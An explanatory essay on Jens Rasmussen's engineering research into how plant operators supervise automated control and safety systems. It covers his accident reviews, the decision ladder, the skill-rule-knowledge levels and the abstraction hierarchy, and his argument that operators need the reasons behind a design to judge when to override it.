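# Rasmussen's requirement that operators be able to follow what an automated system is doing

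## Who was Jens Rasmussen, and what problem did automated plants give him?

Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) was a Danish engineer who studied how people run nuclear reactors, power stations and chemical plants, and how they make mistakes. Part of his work dealt with automation, meaning equipment or software that makes and carries out control decisions without waiting for a person. An operator usually still has to watch the automation and overrule it when it goes wrong. Rasmussen argued that the operator must therefore be able to predict and explain its actions while it works, well enough to judge whether to intervene.

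Operators and designers appear throughout Rasmussen's writing. Operators watch a technical system and act on it while it runs. Designers are the engineers who decided beforehand what the automatic equipment does and what to tell the operators about it. Rasmussen was a designer himself, and he wrote much of his work about operators for other designers.

### From instruments to the people reading them

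Rasmussen wanted to become a biologist, but his father talked him into engineering for the job security and salary, according to Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen's memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering. He took his degree in Copenhagen in 1950. In 1956 he joined Risø, the research establishment of the Danish Atomic Energy Commission, and headed its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987. The department supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments, and Risø had its own research reactors.

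So Rasmussen started with an electronic safety problem. When a reactor's instruments break, the reactor may be in trouble without anyone noticing. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, describes how engineers in the 1960s treated the reliability of nuclear systems as strictly technical. Rasmussen's early reports fit that description. One from 1962 deals with redundancy, which means measuring the same quantity through two or more separate channels so that no harm is done if one channel fails.

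By 1968 Rasmussen was writing about whole plants. Most of *On the reliability of process plants and instrumentation systems* (Rasmussen, 1968) covers measuring channels and automatic control, but the last few pages are about the operator. Engineers had imperfect failure statistics for electronic components, but they had very little general knowledge about the reliability of an operator's decisions.

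Looking back over several decades in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) recalled that his group had set out to design control and safety systems, but that comparing its results with accident records led it to study the interface between human and machine.

Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, reviewed 29 serious nuclear accidents from 1959 to 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical treatment plants and five in hot cells, the shielded chambers where staff handle radioactive material. Human action had started roughly three quarters of the accidents, but a simple slip, such as working the wrong switch by accident, seemed to matter in only three. Most of the accidents began during unusual work such as a first start-up, an experiment or maintenance. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all of them, the operators could have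 chosen the right action and carried it out if they had known the plant's actual state.

He warned that there were few cases and that the judgement was subjective. Accident records also leave out the times an operator noticed the problem and fixed it, so the review can show where operators get stuck but not how often.

### The control room before and after automation

The state of a plant is hard to know from its control room, partly because of how automation changes the operator's job. Rasmussen's 1968 report gives a simple example. An open bath of boiling water will keep something at 100 °C as long as it has enough power, because the boiling point fixes the temperature. No such law keeps the bath at 90 °C, where the temperature depends on the heating power, the surroundings and other factors. Someone or something has to measure the temperature, compare it with the wanted value and adjust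 the heat. Engineers call this a feedback loop.

In a manually controlled plant, the operator reads the gauge, turns the valve and watches the gauge respond. A small mistake shows up on the gauge, and the operator corrects it with the next turn of the valve. Rasmussen thought that after the training period the designer's instructions hardly matter, because experience has replaced them. Conventional instruments also show all the data at once, so the operator can take in the pattern of many meters or read a single one exactly.

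Automation takes over that loop first, with a controller that measures and adjusts. Designers then add alarms, because people are bad at staying attentive during long uneventful stretches and because normal operation can usually be defined well enough for equipment to detect departures from it. In hazardous plants, they also add a safety system that shuts everything down when one of a few selected measurements crosses a limit. They can automate the decision to shut down because that one drastic action is enough in every case.

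The operator still sets the controllers' target values, readjusts them when the process changes, and handles abnormal conditions that do not require a shutdown. Rasmussen called this operator a "supervisory monitor". The work is usually called supervisory control, in which automation controls the process and a person sets goals, watches and steps in. According to Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about the tasks that automation leaves to people, the operator may step in by calling someone more experienced or by taking over personally. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the thinking needed to diagnose the fault.

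Operators step in when there is a disturbance, meaning any departure from intended operation, whether a fault, an outside event or a human action caused it. They are left with the difficult disturbances that neither feedback nor the designers' provisions handle. Feedback corrects many mild disturbances, such as gradual wear. It does not correct what Rasmussen called structural failures, such as a broken signal connection, and it may make them worse, since a controller that no longer receives a true measurement can drive the plant to one of its limits. The designers have provided for the failures they foresaw and could afford to equip for.

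So the leftover cases are mostly strange and rare. In a well-designed plant the most dangerous are the rarest, so Rasmussen thought that instructions for them decay unless the staff practise them. The operator also can't always handle these cases by trial and correction, as with the valve. An emergency stop, for example, is a single decision with large consequences, and the operator can't partly undo it.

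### The decision ladder

To design for such moments, Rasmussen needed to describe how operators get from an alarm to an action. His group recorded operators thinking aloud as they started up thermal power stations, and electronics technicians thinking aloud as they looked for faults in instruments. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, arranged what they said into a diagram that engineers now call the decision ladder. One leg goes up from the first signal to an understanding of the situation, and the other comes down from the choice of a goal to the hand movements that carry it out. A novice would have to go through the full sequence.

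The boxes of the diagram are rather abstract, so take a household smoke alarm as an illustration:

1. **Activation.** The alarm sounds, and you realise that something needs doing.
2. **Observation.** What is going on? You look and sniff. There is haze in the kitchen and a pan on the hob.
3. **Identification.** What lies behind it? Oil is overheating in the pan, so this is neither a fault in the wiring nor a dying battery.
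4. **Interpretation.** What will the effect be? The oil may catch fire, dinner is at risk, and a child is asleep upstairs.
5. **Evaluation.** Which goal comes first? Saving the dinner and protecting the child may call for different actions, and you have to weigh them. The choice settles the state you want to reach: a cold hob, no smoke, nobody hurt.
6. **Definition of the task.** Which change would bring that state about? The heat has to go off and the pan needs a cover.
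7. **Formulation of a procedure.** How, and in what order? Hob off, lid on, leave the pan where it is, then open the window.
8. **Execution.** You do it.

Experienced people seldom go through every step of the ladder. Someone whose smoke alarm sounds whenever they make toast hears it and immediately flaps a tea towel under the detector. A practised cook glances at the haze and recognises burning oil, without collecting observations and reasoning about them. Someone who once took a fire course knows to cover burning oil with a lid and not to use water, without weighing goals first. Rasmussen drew these shortcuts as lines from one leg of the ladder to the other, and added that people may also start partway up or change the order of the steps.

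Rasmussen regarded these mental shortcuts as useful rather than sloppy. Conscious reasoning is flexible, but it is slow and can hold little at a time, and the shortcuts let a person handle far more. His "hybrid model" therefore describes the operator as having two processors that work together. The fast, subconscious one handles perception and practised movement, and maintains a running picture of how the surroundings behave. The slow, conscious one need not act while events match that picture. When they do not match, or when no suitable picture is available, it is alerted and starts to reason.

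The running picture is one kind of mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. Rasmussen called its effect the operators' "process feel". He noticed that operators kept this picture up to date using signals no designer had intended, such as the clicking of relays.

The recordings fit this account fairly well. Power-station operators rarely mentioned a number from a meter and hardly ever planned aloud. They spoke of whole conditions, such as a boiler being ready for start-up, and went into detail only when something unfamiliar came up. But people cannot report what they do subconsciously. When someone in the conference audience asked which part of the mechanism such recordings could reveal, Rasmussen answered, "So far I don't know." Plant malfunctions were also too rare to record many, so the detailed evidence on fault-finding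 comes from 40 sessions with the electronics technicians. The ladder is better supported as a list of the things an operator may have to work out than as a theory of the mind.

Kant traces the two processors to *Voyage autour de ma chambre*, a book from the 1790s in which Xavier de Maistre divides himself into a soul and a beast. While the soul thinks, the beast makes toast. It reaches for the tongs out of habit and burns its hand, because a burning log has rolled onto them.

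Shortcuts go wrong in control rooms in much the same way. Rasmussen wrote in 1968 that operators may mistake a complicated failure for a coincidence of several trivial ones, such as faulty instruments, because they see trivial failures every day. His favourite example came from astronomy. In 1795 Lalande, who was mapping the sky, found that a star had moved between two nights. He knew that stars do not move like that, so he crossed out the first observation and put a question mark next to the second. The star was in fact the planet Neptune, which astronomers did not discover for another half-century. Rasmussen thought Lalande was recording numbers by routine and never asked what would follow if they were correct.

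### The improviser in the system

Kant gives two reasons from Rasmussen's work for keeping an operator in the plant. A designer cannot list every combination of rare faults in advance, and extra equipment for a very rare fault may cost more than anyone will pay. An operator who understands the plant can work out a response that nobody prepared beforehand. Rasmussen's colleague Andersen, in *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*, describes the operator as the flexible element who "completes the design of the technical system".

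This same flexibility makes it hard for designers to estimate how safe a plant is, because they need components with known behaviour and the operator is there to do things that nobody planned. In *Notes on Human Factors Problems in Process Plant Reliability and Safety Prediction*, which Kant quotes, Rasmussen and Taylor (1976) called the human element "the imp of the system". An inventive person makes inventive errors, whose effects nobody can predict, and may well misread an unfamiliar situation and react to something that is not happening.

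In about a third of the accidents that Rasmussen reviewed in 1969, someone had departed from a prescribed procedure. He still thought designers should try giving operators better information before tightening discipline, because the ability to adapt is one of the reasons for having an operator. Procedures of this sort also guard against rare dangers and are a nuisance on ordinary days, so operators "improve" them.

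Rasmussen became more sceptical of blaming operators over the years. In 1976 he cited the finding that people play a major role in 70% of major failures and accidents as a reason to study operators. In 1997 he cited a similar figure, 70 to 80%, but said it was unsurprising. Practically nobody follows work rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so, and an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule before an accident.

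The other solution would be to have a computer diagnose the fault and direct the operator to the remedy. Rasmussen had considered this in 1968 and thought it inadvisable. Designers want an operator's judgement partly because they are unsure of their own analysis, and a display that points to the most probable cause may suppress the alertness and inventiveness they need from the operator. He wrote that an operator who is to make the decision must feel qualified and responsible, "not a mere link in an automatic procedure".

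## What does the requirement say, and what is the argument for it?

If a computer does not tell operators what to do, they have to know enough to work it out for themselves. Rasmussen wrote for roughly twenty years about what they need to know. In the 1960s he mainly wanted operators to understand the plant. By 1987 he also wanted them to understand why the designers made the automatic equipment act as it does.

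### What Rasmussen wrote, and when

An early version is in the 1968 report on plant reliability, where Rasmussen described two ways for a designer to prepare for failures. The designer can foresee particular failures and build the diagnosis and response into the equipment, or use training and instruction to give the operator "a thorough understanding of the nature of the plant" and of how it responds to abnormal situations. Rasmussen saw marked advantages and drawbacks in both.

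The following year Rasmussen said more about what this understanding is for, sorting the operator's tasks by how familiar the situation is. Routine work needs trained responses but no physical insight. Operators can rely on experience for problems they have met before, and may have written instructions for new problems that the designer foresaw. In conditions nobody foresaw, the operator has to "predict plant response to different possible countermeasures", using a detailed physical understanding of the system and a clear idea of which goal matters most.

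In short, operators must be able to run the process in their heads and try out each countermeasure there before they touch anything. This is a fair paraphrase of the 1969 passage, though Rasmussen does not use those words in his papers of 1968, 1969 or 1987.

In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and his Risø colleague Goodstein (1987) extended the demand to the automation. They wanted operators to understand the system's responses well enough to notice the effects of their own errors and deal with them intelligently. To judge when to override an automatic safety system, the operators who watch it also need "the whole decision background including reasons for design of the protection system".

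In *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judges that Rasmussen was perhaps the strongest influence on Bainbridge's 1983 paper.

These statements require only that operators know enough about a plant to decide whether to intervene. How much they need to know therefore depends on what they are allowed to do. An operator who can only press a stop button needs to know less than one who may disable an interlock, a device that blocks an action until certain conditions hold.

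### The argument, step by step

Rasmussen and Goodstein spread their argument over several pages. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Designers cannot foresee every disturbance, so neither automation nor written instructions will cover them all.
2. Designers therefore need someone on site who can take over competently. Rasmussen and Goodstein call the operator the designer's representative there.
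3. Designers are usually not completely sure of the automation either, even for the disturbances they did foresee. They tell operators to check that it acts properly and to step in if it doesn't.
4. To judge whether it is acting properly, an operator has to work out what state the plant is in, which goal comes first and what action would serve that goal. The designer answered the same questions when designing the automation.
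5. The operator therefore needs what the designer used to answer them, including the reasons for the design.

Rasmussen, who had been collecting evidence about unforeseen disturbances since the 1960s, reviewed the 29 nuclear accidents and found that they developed differently in chemical plants and in reactors. In chemical plants, operators lost track of the situation among all the valves, tubes and vessels, and the accident happened immediately after the wrong action. In reactors, there was usually a delay. Staff left the plant in an unsafe state after an experiment or a repair, and the operator at the console later missed the signs, misread them or did not believe them. Only a very few accidents, such as explosions, happened too fast for anyone to prevent.

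Many mistakes by reactor operators only trigger an automatic shutdown and never become accidents, which could have distorted this picture. Rasmussen therefore also reviewed about a hundred air accidents from 1959 to 1967, since aircraft have no such shutdown. Simple slips again played only a small part. Most of the failures came when crews had to adjust their procedures while keeping many things in mind. A typical case was landing in bad weather, when pilots had to combine what they saw outside with their instrument readings.

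Human action had started about three quarters of the nuclear accidents, but only 10% of the failures in a British reporting scheme that also counted minor faults were attributed to people. Rasmussen also inferred from this difference that designers foresee human failures less well than technical ones, so more human failures grow into accidents. The inference is plausible but loosely supported, because the two figures come from different collections with different ways of counting. Accident records also leave out the disturbances that designers foresaw and blocked, so they can't be used to work out what share of all disturbances is unforeseen.

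In 1968 Rasmussen had explained a more technical basis for the designers' doubts about their own automation. Unlike a feedback loop, an automatic safety system cannot reverse its action if the result is bad. It can also shut the plant down for no reason, which is expensive but obvious, or a hidden fault can keep it from acting when there is danger.

Regular tests help with hidden faults, but designers want a safety system to fail so rarely that no test of reasonable length could confirm its failure rate. They can add equipment that tests the system automatically, but Rasmussen wrote that in many cases this only moves the reliability problem into the testing equipment. The chain of checks has to end somewhere, and in practice it often ends with the operator.

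The most debatable claim in the argument is that checking the automation means working through its decision again. People can check many things without doing that. For example, anyone can see that a lift door has failed to close without knowing how the lift decides when to close it. Whether an operator's check can be that simple depends on how the designer has divided the work.

### Separate goals

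Rasmussen and Goodstein examined two common ways of dividing work between the designer and the operator. In one, the two have separate goals. The designer deals with abnormal situations that develop too fast for people to handle, or that could do too much harm if people got them wrong. The designer analyses a representative set of these, chooses measurements that identify them, and automates a reliable response such as a shutdown. The operator keeps the plant producing within the limits set by this protection, and gets an early warning when the protection is about to act.

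In principle, responsibility is cleanly divided, with the designer answering for safety and the operator for production. Each works through a separate decision ladder, and neither needs to know what the other concluded at the intermediate steps.

The operator's job seldom stays separate from the automatic system's, because designers usually also instruct operators to make sure that the protection works. In an invented example, a tank has a valve that closes by itself when the liquid reaches 90% of the tank's height. The operator's job is to keep the level near 60%, and for that they only need to know that the valve closes at 90%. But the operator is then also told to close the valve by hand if the automatic system fails.

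One day the gauge reads 91% and the valve is still open. The valve may be stuck, the gauge may be wrong, or the designer may have built in a ten-second delay so that a splash doesn't stop production. To decide what to do, the operator has to know about the delay and why it is there, and judge whether ten seconds is still safe today, when the tank is filling twice as fast as usual. The operator is then solving the designer's problem with less information than the designer had.

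Rasmussen and Goodstein describe this as a single decision on which designer and operator work closely together, even though their jobs are formally separate. This description may be too general. When the right action is simple enough for anyone to see whether it has happened, as with the lift door, an operator can check it without knowing much about the design. But such cases are less common in a hazardous plant than one might expect, because a missing action can mean either that the protection has failed or that it isn't time to act yet.

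### Diagnosis by the operator, remedy by the designer

The other division splits a single decision between the designer and the operators. Operators can hardly work out how to reconfigure a plant in the middle of a major fault, so the designer does that analysis in advance for a number of typical events, such as a small or a large break in a steam pipe, and writes a procedure for each. The symptoms vary too much for the designer to analyse in advance, so the operators diagnose which event they are facing and take out the procedure with that label.

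Rasmussen and Goodstein warn that having operators follow a procedure as an order will be unreliable, because real events are much more varied than the designer's categories. The available equipment also changes from day to day because of maintenance and mistakes made during repairs. They conclude that operators should treat the procedure as recommended practice and adapt it to the event they face.

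Adapting a procedure safely takes knowledge that the procedure itself usually leaves out. Suppose it tells the operator to start pump B, but pump B has been dismantled. Pump C moves the same amount of water. Perhaps the designer chose B because it was closer to the tank, in which case C will do. Or perhaps B has its own power supply, and the designer wanted a pump that would keep running if the main supply failed. The operator can't tell which from the instruction alone. They need to know the designer's assumptions, and they have to make a decision that the procedure was meant to settle for them.

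After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, some engineers wanted to take over the diagnosis as well. They proposed procedures based on symptoms, which lead operators from one observation to the next until they reach a diagnosis. Others proposed computers that would advise operators from stored tables of alarm patterns. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that both might give trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong ones in rare events, which the designers might not have foreseen, and that operators would then lose confidence in them.

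They preferred to give operators the designer's models of the plant and a computer to help apply those models to current measurements. The designer's foresight would then supplement on-site analysis without replacing it.

### Causes and reasons

Operators need two kinds of explanation as background. Causes explain why something happened, working up from the parts. For example, a bearing might wear out and stop a pump, which reduces the flow of coolant and heats up the reactor core. Reasons explain why a designer arranged something in a certain way, working down from its purpose. The core must stay cool even if a pump stops, for example, so there are two pumps on separate power supplies.

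Rasmussen had written in 1983 about describing one system at several levels, from its physical form up to its purpose, which engineers call the abstraction hierarchy. You can find out why a pump is there by looking at the functions it serves, one level up, and how the plant provides cooling by looking at the pumps and pipes, one level down. Causes of a malfunction spread upward through the levels, while the reasons for how a part should work come from the levels above it.

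Operators need to know the purposes even to recognise that something is wrong. A pump standing still counts as a fault if it should be running, but is normal if it is the spare. Rasmussen and Goodstein make the general point that a state is a fault only relative to what somebody intended.

Plant manuals contain a great deal about causes, including performance charts for pumps, tables of the properties of steam, and the calculation methods that engineers learn as students. Reasons are much harder to find. Many are company habits or an individual designer's preferences, and nobody wrote them down for the operators. Rasmussen and Goodstein report that operating organisations often have trouble finding out from suppliers why a system is as it is. Someone has to find the minutes of old project meetings, because the person who knew has moved to another job. The nuclear industry partly made up for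 this by keeping technical advisers on site or on call.

In a plant of moderate size and risk, the missing reasons may do little harm, because most functions matter in situations that occur fairly often and operators see for themselves what each function is for. A large hazardous plant also has equipment for events that may never occur in an operator's career. Operators won't learn from experience why that equipment is there, and they may see it as a nuisance. Not knowing the reason becomes crucial when they have to consider overruling an interlock in a critical situation, because they may know exactly what the interlock blocks without knowing what it protects.

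In one case story collected by Rasmussen and Taylor, automatic equipment worked as designed but still surprised the operators. A reactor was in hot shutdown, with steam bypassing the turbine and going to the condenser. A safety device that responded to temperature had disconnected a controller from the main steam valves.

The controller was an integral controller, which adds up the gap between the measured and target steam flow for as long as the gap lasts. It could no longer move the valves to close the gap, so the sum kept growing. When the temperature had risen far enough, the device restored the connection. The accumulated signal reached the valves all at once, and they opened fully and caused a major pressure surge.

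The procedure for this situation was to switch to manual control while the connection was cut, but the operators had not followed it. The procedure looks like a formality to anyone who doesn't know that the controller keeps adding. Rasmussen and Taylor do not say whether these operators knew this. They comment that operators find it hard to foresee how instruments will work, especially in abnormal situations, and that it is unclear how practical procedures are or how far operators follow them.

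A case like this makes it plausible that knowing the reasons for a design helps operators, but it doesn't show how much. Rasmussen and Goodstein report no experiment in which operators who knew the reasons for a design overrode it more wisely than operators who didn't. Here they rely on reasoning and on the experience of people who run plants.

### Operators also override wrongly

Giving operators the power to override assumes that they will mostly use it well, but Rasmussen's own material contains many cases of operators disbelieving a correct warning. Rasmussen and Taylor describe a power-station rule that the operator must disconnect the load if the frequency meter falls below 58 cycles per second, to save the generator. An operator who has only seen such readings from a faulty meter may reasonably come to treat them as a reason to recalibrate the meter instead. This happened during the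 great power failure of 1965 in the United States, and a generator was lost as a result.

In another case, staff at a reactor had blocked several hundred coolant tubes with rubber disks for a test and then failed to remove every disk. A later test clearly showed that one tube was still blocked. The shift supervisor did not recognise the problem, and a mechanic adjusted the gauge until it gave a normal reading. Part of the fuel melted.

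An invented example shows how serious this is for the argument. Suppose that an automatic safety system acts 10,000 times across many plants and is wrong 10 times, and that operators overrule 1% of its correct actions. They would make about 100 mistaken overrides, while overriding could have helped in at most 10 cases. The more reliable the automation, the better operators have to be at telling its rare errors from its correct but surprising actions. If they are only fairly good at this, the plant may be safer without their intervention.

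Rasmussen and Goodstein recognized this danger. Directly after saying that operators need the whole background, they called mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions one of the major prediction problems in safety assessment. On their account, the risk of wrong overrides is a reason to explain more to operators, since someone who knows what a safety action is for is better able to see that it is justified.

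This reply works for some errors, but less well for an explosion at a chemical plant in Texas City, another of the 1976 case stories. Butadiene, a flammable gas, was leaking through a valve. A flow meter showed a steady flow, but the operator believed the valve was closed and concluded that the meter was out of adjustment. A closed valve and a continuing flow together suggest a leak, and anyone who considers the two facts together can see that without inside knowledge of the design. Rasmussen and Taylor thought that skilled operators compare each reading separately with what they expect, and do not investigate further if a familiar explanation fits.

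Rasmussen had seen the same habit in his early recordings of electronics technicians looking for faults. Even in cases his group had designed with an obvious shortcut, the technicians found the fault by their standard routine and did little reasoning from the physics of the circuit. So an operator may well have the knowledge but not use it, because a familiar explanation comes to mind first and seems good enough.

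Rasmussen attributed much of this to goals. In routine work it makes sense to assume the most probable explanation, since that gives the best results on average. In a dangerous situation the operator should also consider what will happen if the improbable explanation is true. Rasmussen hoped that a computer display could interrupt the routine by changing its form when conditions changed. The cases suggest that understanding is not sufficient for good overrides, but they give no reason to expect better ones from operators who understand less.

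### Strict procedures and tighter automation

A designer could instead take these decisions away from operators. Taylor, who wrote the second half of Rasmussen and Taylor's report, described such a scheme, called "limited operator responsibility". The designer provides a safety system that can return the plant to a safe state from any unsafe one. Operators are then free to improve production as they like, since nothing they do can introduce a danger. If safety still requires a few manual actions, operators learn them by drill and have nothing to decide. Interlocks prevent the operator errors that the designer has foreseen.

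The scheme makes it easier to show that a plant is safe, because an interlock is much easier to predict than "the imp of the system". In the first half of the report, Rasmussen accepted that engineers can predict human reliability only for familiar tasks that people practise often. He thought a prediction acceptable for freer tasks only if the operator could check the effect of an action and undo it. He recommended automatic protection because it replaces unexpected tasks at unpredictable moments with tasks that people can plan and train for. It also takes some of the stress off the operator, because the designer has accepted responsibility for safety.

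So Rasmussen did not oppose automatic protection, and neither he nor Taylor thought that operators should improvise wherever they could. But Taylor pointed out that the scheme requires the designer to have foreseen every failure state, including those caused by operators' errors or errors in the design, or at least to accept responsibility for them. He added that the necessary analysis was too expensive for most process plants at the time.

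The case stories suggest how much there is to foresee. At one nuclear plant, workers had rewired a valve without authorisation, and afterwards the control-room lights showed it open when it was closed. The workers had checked its position from a slot in the end of the stem, but the gate inside did not line up with the slot as they believed. Gas containing hydrogen took the wrong route and exploded. An interlock relying on the same position signal would have received the same false signal as the operators.

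At another plant, an electrician was tracing a type of electrical fault that occurred occasionally and had no approved procedure. He put a connecting wire in the wrong place and briefly cut the power to instruments of several safety systems. Rasmussen and Taylor remark that procedures for repairing live equipment cannot cover every possible fault.

Strict procedures therefore have the same weakness as the automation they accompany, because both depend on what the designer foresaw. They are safer where that foresight is good, but a shutdown system can work well even if its designer foresaw little. It can stop the process whenever the pressure is too high, whatever the cause, as long as stopping is safe. This works for many plants with a safe state that the equipment can reach from any operating condition, but not for an aeroplane, which can't simply stop in flight.

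In 1987, Rasmussen and Goodstein wrote that real systems would have to combine all the approaches. They described an arrangement close to Taylor's, in which the designer's system handles safety and the operators optimise production under its protection. Read this way, the requirement is conditional. Designers can avoid it by taking a safety decision entirely on themselves, along with responsibility for every case they failed to foresee. If they also tell the operator to watch the protection and overrule it when it is wrong, they must explain to the operator how it decides and why.

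## What does it take to run a technical process in one's head?

An operator supervising automation has to predict what it will do while it is running. People make such predictions all day without effort. Drivers in heavy traffic, for example, anticipate the movements of many other cars while thinking about something else. Yet in laboratory tests, people can distinguish only about seven grades along a single scale. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, concluded that people have more than one way of processing information, and that it makes little sense to discuss their mental capacity without saying which one they are using.

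### A simulation that runs by itself

This 1974 report already describes the two processors of Rasmussen's hybrid model, one fast and subconscious and the other slow and conscious. It gives more detail on how the fast one makes predictions. Rasmussen compared it to an analog computer, in which voltages rise and fall in the same pattern as the quantities they stand for. To predict where a swinging weight will be, an analog computer uses a voltage that swings as the weight would, rather than calculating one position after another.

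In Rasmussen's account, the subconscious processor simulates a person's body and surroundings in a similar way, in real time. This would explain how people make movements that are too fast for their senses to correct, such as catching their balance on ice. What the person sees and hears keeps the simulation synchronized with the present. Its representation of how things behave changes much more slowly, as the person gains experience.

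A person can know a system well and still predict it wrongly if their mental simulation starts from the wrong place. Rasmussen's example is someone who enters a familiar part of town by an unfamiliar road. They take wrong turns at corners they know well until they stop and work out where they are. Rasmussen described this as a loss of synchronism between the simulation and the real surroundings.

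People usually notice such a mismatch, though they may not know what they have noticed. Rasmussen quotes a story from Pribram about a noisy elevated railway in New York. After the city tore it down, people who lived along the line woke at night and called the police about something strange they couldn't describe. Many of the calls came at times when a train used to pass.

A control room operator whose mental simulation matches the state of the plant needs very little information. Rasmussen's group saw operators respond correctly to the same warning signal in different ways at different stages of a start-up, perhaps without realising it, because they knew from their own earlier actions what the signal meant at each stage. In an automated plant, the simulation can easily stop matching the plant, and an alarm is then usually what alerts the operator, who has to start at the bottom of the decision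 ladder by working out what is going on.

From there the conscious processor has to do the reasoning, and it can represent a system in several ways. Suppose ropes and pulleys inside a box connect two levers, and someone wants to know how the second lever moves when they pull the first. They can picture the ropes and follow the movement from pulley to pulley, make a sketch, or write equations.

Rasmussen thought that designers mostly use equations and then turn the results into instructions for the operator. An operator who carries out the instructions benefits from the designer's model of the plant without having a model of their own.

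With practice, work passes from the slow processor to the fast one. Learner drivers tell themselves when to release the throttle and press the clutch. Experienced drivers change gear while planning a meeting, and may no longer be able to say what information they use. Rasmussen doubted that it helps to send experienced drivers back to school after an accident to recite braking distances, because skilled driving doesn't use the kind of thinking the lesson improves.

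Rasmussen called the model "a very crude sketch" and made it for engineers designing displays. He based it on everyday examples, his reading of the psychology of the time, and recordings of people thinking aloud. It can account for how someone is quick in one situation and helpless in another, but Rasmussen offered it as a framework for future experiments.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

By the early 1980s Rasmussen was distinguishing three levels of behaviour, which he discussed at length in 1983. Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, describe them as follows:

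- Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that runs with little conscious control, such as steering a car.
- Rule-based behaviour starts when a person recognises a situation and applies a rule for it. The rule may come from experience or from an instruction.
- Knowledge-based behaviour is what remains when no rule fits. The person has to use a mental model of how the system works, and make a new plan.

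People use the levels together. Someone who decides to go home for dinner may get there without making another decision, as long as nothing disturbs the drive. They follow the familiar route by rule and steer by skill, and they start to reason only if they find the road closed.

The level at which an operator works depends more on the person and the situation than on the instrument. Rasmussen showed this with a flow meter. An operator adjusting the flow by hand keeps the needle on the mark, responding to its movements as directly as a driver responds to the edge of the road. An operator who has closed the valve and still sees a small flow may have a rule to recalibrate the meter. If the needle shows the same flow after recalibration, the rule no longer helps. The operator then has to ask what the water could physically be doing, and may think of a leak. The operator at Texas City stopped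 at the rule and blamed the meter for a flow through a closed valve.

Two operators from Three Mile Island described the same difficulty to Congress. Frederick said the instruments were designed for the accidents the designers had anticipated, and could lead operators to wrong inferences in any other. He was interpreting a gauge by the emergency procedure, so he took a high reading to mean that there was too much water in the system. Faust said they had been trying to decide which of several procedures to use, but nobody had written one for what was happening.

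Skill-based behaviour can keep pace with a fast machine. In tracking experiments by Pew, people stopped correcting their errors one by one and began to produce a learned pattern once the target moved back and forth 0.5 to 1 times a second. Rule-based behaviour can also be quick, since recognising a situation takes little time. But both rely on the machine behaving as it has before. An operator needs knowledge-based behaviour, the slowest of the three, to follow automation through an unforeseen disturbance.

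Whether an operator can reason fast enough depends on the plant. Rasmussen wrote in 1974 that operators can protect a plant only if there is a reasonable delay between a fault and its consequences. In process plants, the delay often comes from the time energy or material takes to build up. If a heater supplies more power than the cooling removes, the temperature takes time to reach a dangerous value, as does the pressure when more gas enters a vessel than leaves it. An operator can reason through a disturbance in a large, slow tank, while a disturbance in an electrical circuit would be over in a second.

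### One plant at five levels

Knowledge-based reasoning needs a mental model, but nobody can keep every pipe, valve and wire of a plant in mind at once. People therefore describe the plant differently depending on the problem they are solving. Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, give the example of a mechanical watch. Its owner only needs to think of it as something that tells the time. A watchmaker repairing it also thinks about functions such as the wheel train, and about the movements of single parts.

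Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes a system at five levels. The table applies them to an invented plant in which a tank supplies cooling water to a vessel where a chemical reaction produces heat.

| Level | What it describes | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Making the product without overheating the vessel |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass, energy and information | As much heat leaves the vessel as the reaction produces; as much water enters the tank as leaves it |
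| Generalised functions | Standard functions, whatever equipment performs them | Storing water, holding its level steady, transferring heat |
| Physical functions | How the particular equipment works | A motor opens the inlet valve, up to a limit; an electric pump drives water around the vessel |
| Physical form | Shape, material and location | A steel tank with a floor of 5 m²; a valve on the north wall; a weld near the bottom of the tank |

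One function of the plant is to hold the water level steady. The reason for this is found at the next level of description up, where new water has to replace the water that leaves. How the plant does it is found at the next level down, where a motor opens and closes the inlet valve.

The same questions apply one step higher. The water has to balance because the vessel would otherwise overheat, and the plant balances it by holding the level steady. The steady level, which needed a reason at the previous step, is now the means of balancing the water.

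Going up a level adds information as well as removing detail. A perfect drawing of every pipe wouldn't show how much cooling the reaction needs. The levels also don't match one to one. A fire hose could fill the tank if the inlet valve jammed, and the same tank could supply a sprinkler system. An operator who thinks of the valve as "something that lets water in" is more likely to think of the hose than one who thinks of it as "the valve on the north wall".

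According to Rasmussen and Lind, disturbances spread upward through the levels, while the purpose at the top determines the states the plant should be in. In the cooling plant, a cracked weld lets water out, which upsets the water balance and eventually threatens the vessel. In the other direction, the vessel's need for cooling determines how much water the tank must deliver, which determines how far the valve should open. They point out that operators can therefore look for a difference between the actual and the intended state at any level. This gives operators something to look for even when the fault is new to them.

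The best level at which to search for a fault depends on what the operator wants to do. Knowing which balance is upset may be enough to keep production going, but repairing the plant requires finding the physical fault, such as a crack. Rasmussen pointed out in 1974 that an operator can correct a power balance by reducing the power input, whether the trouble lies in the heater, the load or the coolant, and can look for the cause once the plant is safe.

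Rasmussen and Lind saw that choosing the right level is circular, because the choice depends on the operator's goal, the goal depends on the state of the plant, and the state of the plant is what the operator is trying to find out. They concluded that operators need a sensible strategy for searching through the levels and deciding what to deal with first.

### How people search for faults

The 40 recordings of electronics technicians show what people do without such a strategy. The technicians relied more on their standard routine when measuring was easy, as in an ordinary workshop. There they made a rapid series of measurements and judged each one separately, guided by a kind of map of the usual signal routes, with convenient places to measure and the values to expect there. When measurements were unpleasant or risky, Rasmussen found that they thought carefully about the information they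 had and how the equipment worked.

The technicians took more measurements so that they could reason less. The fewer measurements a search uses, the more reasoning it needs. Taking more is sensible at a workbench, but a plant operator often can't, because the instruments are fixed and the process keeps running.

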